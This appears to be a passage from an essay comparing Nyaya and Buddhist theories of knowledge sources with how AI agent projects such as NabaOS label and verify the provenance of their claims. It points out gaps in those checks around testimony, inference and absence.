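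In *Vedantic AI*, Katakam (2026) proposes that systems label their answers by source of knowledge, using six categories, and require at least two sources for any answer where a mistake would be serious. Chitragupta, a software project for AI agents, attaches six similar labels to the knowledge an agent stores. In *A Mīmāmsā Inspired Framework for Instruction Sequencing in AI Agents*, Srinivasan (2025) uses the Mimamsa rules for ordering commands. This is perhaps the closest fit between a school and its modern use, since Mimamsakas spent much of their effort on Vedic commands, but the rules are not a way to judge whether a statement is true.

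Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether labels like these help people decide what to believe. Basu argues that the labels give users signals they can act on, but tested only the software. Earlier experiments give some reason for caution, because showing people how uncertain a model was did little to improve their decisions. A label that names the source might do better, since people would have some idea where to look next.

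### Whose perception is a tool output?

The projects disagree about what the Indian terms refer to.

| Project | What corresponds to perception | What corresponds to testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Basu | The output of a tool | An outside source that the agent cites |
| Kadaboina | A measurement or a structured record | A citation |
| Sathish | Facts stated in the puzzle | Laws of logic and other general principles |
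| Katakam | Retrieving information | Agreement with sources |
| Dana and Adnyana | Awareness of place, time and circumstance | The origin and authority of the texts used |

When an agent fetches a web page, Basu's scheme classifies the page's content as testimony, while Katakam's classifies the retrieval as perception. The puzzle solver in Sathish's study "perceives" that Bob has the dog by reading a sentence, which is how people learn from testimony. The study also counts the laws of logic as testimony, although no speaker has to vouch for them. Dana and Adnyana classify ignorance of temple rules as a failure of perception, but people learn such rules from texts and teachers.

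The *Nyaya-sutra* defines perception as a cognition arising from contact between a sense and its object. New World Encyclopedia's *Pramana* describes a source of knowledge as part of a trio with a knower and the thing known. Calling a tool's output "perception" therefore raises the question of who the knower is. The mail server stores the emails but is presumably not aware of them. The model receives text about them, and whether it is aware of anything is an open question. The user is certainly a knower, but she has only read the model's sentence. For her, "Alice sent you three emails" is testimony at best, or else a sign from which she can infer what is in her mailbox.

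The label can also hide the fact that a claim rests on someone's testimony. Suppose one of the emails says that the deadline has moved to Friday. The search result shows that Alice wrote this, but only her word supports the claim that the deadline has moved. A checker that just compares the answer with the receipt could accept both claims as perception. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026), a proposal for medical AI that doesn't use Indian categories, has a rule that would prevent this. A claim keeps its original type, so a patient's report stays a report, and an inference from it can be no stronger than the report.

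### What the checks leave out

To check a claim labelled as testimony, NabaOS confirms that the agent fetched the page it cites, which doesn't show that the page supports the claim. Kadaboina's protocol also confirms that the quoted passage is on the page. *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI research system that sorts claims by type without drawing on Indian theory, uses a language model to judge whether the abstract of a cited paper supports the claim. Kadaboina concedes that someone could set up a page of false information and have an agent cite it. None of these checks establishes that the page's author is a trustworthy speaker, so in Nyaya terms fetching a page gives the agent a statement but not necessarily testimony.

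The check on inferences has a similar gap. The claim that Alice seems worried passes if the search found emails from her. In the classical example, this is like confirming that there is smoke on the mountain without asking whether smoke always comes with fire. Nyaya and Buddhist philosophers put most of their effort into studying that link. Basu says the system doesn't test whether the agent's reasoning is valid.

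The checker requires only an empty search result to conclude that something is absent. But the search may have covered only one folder, or the user may have misspelled Alice's surname. Dharmakirti allowed people to infer that something was absent only if they would have perceived it had it been there. The medical proposal applies much the same idea to allergies. "No allergies documented" may mean that nobody asked, which is very different from a negative test. Software that shortens both to "no known allergies" could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug.

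Basu calls the use of Nyaya "an engineering adaptation, not a philosophical interpretation", so it would be unfair to judge NabaOS as scholarship. Its labels can be useful even if Vatsyayana would not have recognised them. But *ScientistOne* and the medical proposal show that engineers can sort claims by origin without the Indian categories. Developers would gain more from the classical theories if they also used the theories' accounts of what makes a speaker trustworthy and a sign reliable.

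### Does a label confirm the claim?

Nyaya philosophers held that a person can confirm a belief by identifying its source. When a model labels the source of its own answer, someone has to check the label before it can help confirm the answer, because the label comes from the same system whose answer is in question.

A signed receipt is better evidence because separate software produces it. If the answer and the receipt both show three emails, the user has good confirmation that the model reported the search correctly, but she still doesn't know whether the search itself worked. In the NabaOS test, 98.7% of the claims marked "fully verified" were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data. Those claims had valid receipts but didn't come from a source of knowledge.

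NabaOS also ranks its labels by confidence, with perception highest, then inference, then comparison. The classical theory doesn't rank sources by truth, because genuine testimony is as true as genuine perception. However, apparent perception and apparent testimony can differ in how often they turn out to be genuine. Knowing these rates would help a user, but they have to come from testing particular tools and authors, not from the list of sources.

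Claims with no tool evidence were still correct 71.2% of the time, so an "ungrounded" label is a reason to look for support before relying on a claim, not to reject it.

Katakam's two-source rule is stricter than Nyaya, which holds that one genuine source is enough for knowledge. The rule is a sensible way to confirm high-stakes decisions if the sources are independent, but a model's memory of its training text and a page it has just retrieved may not be.
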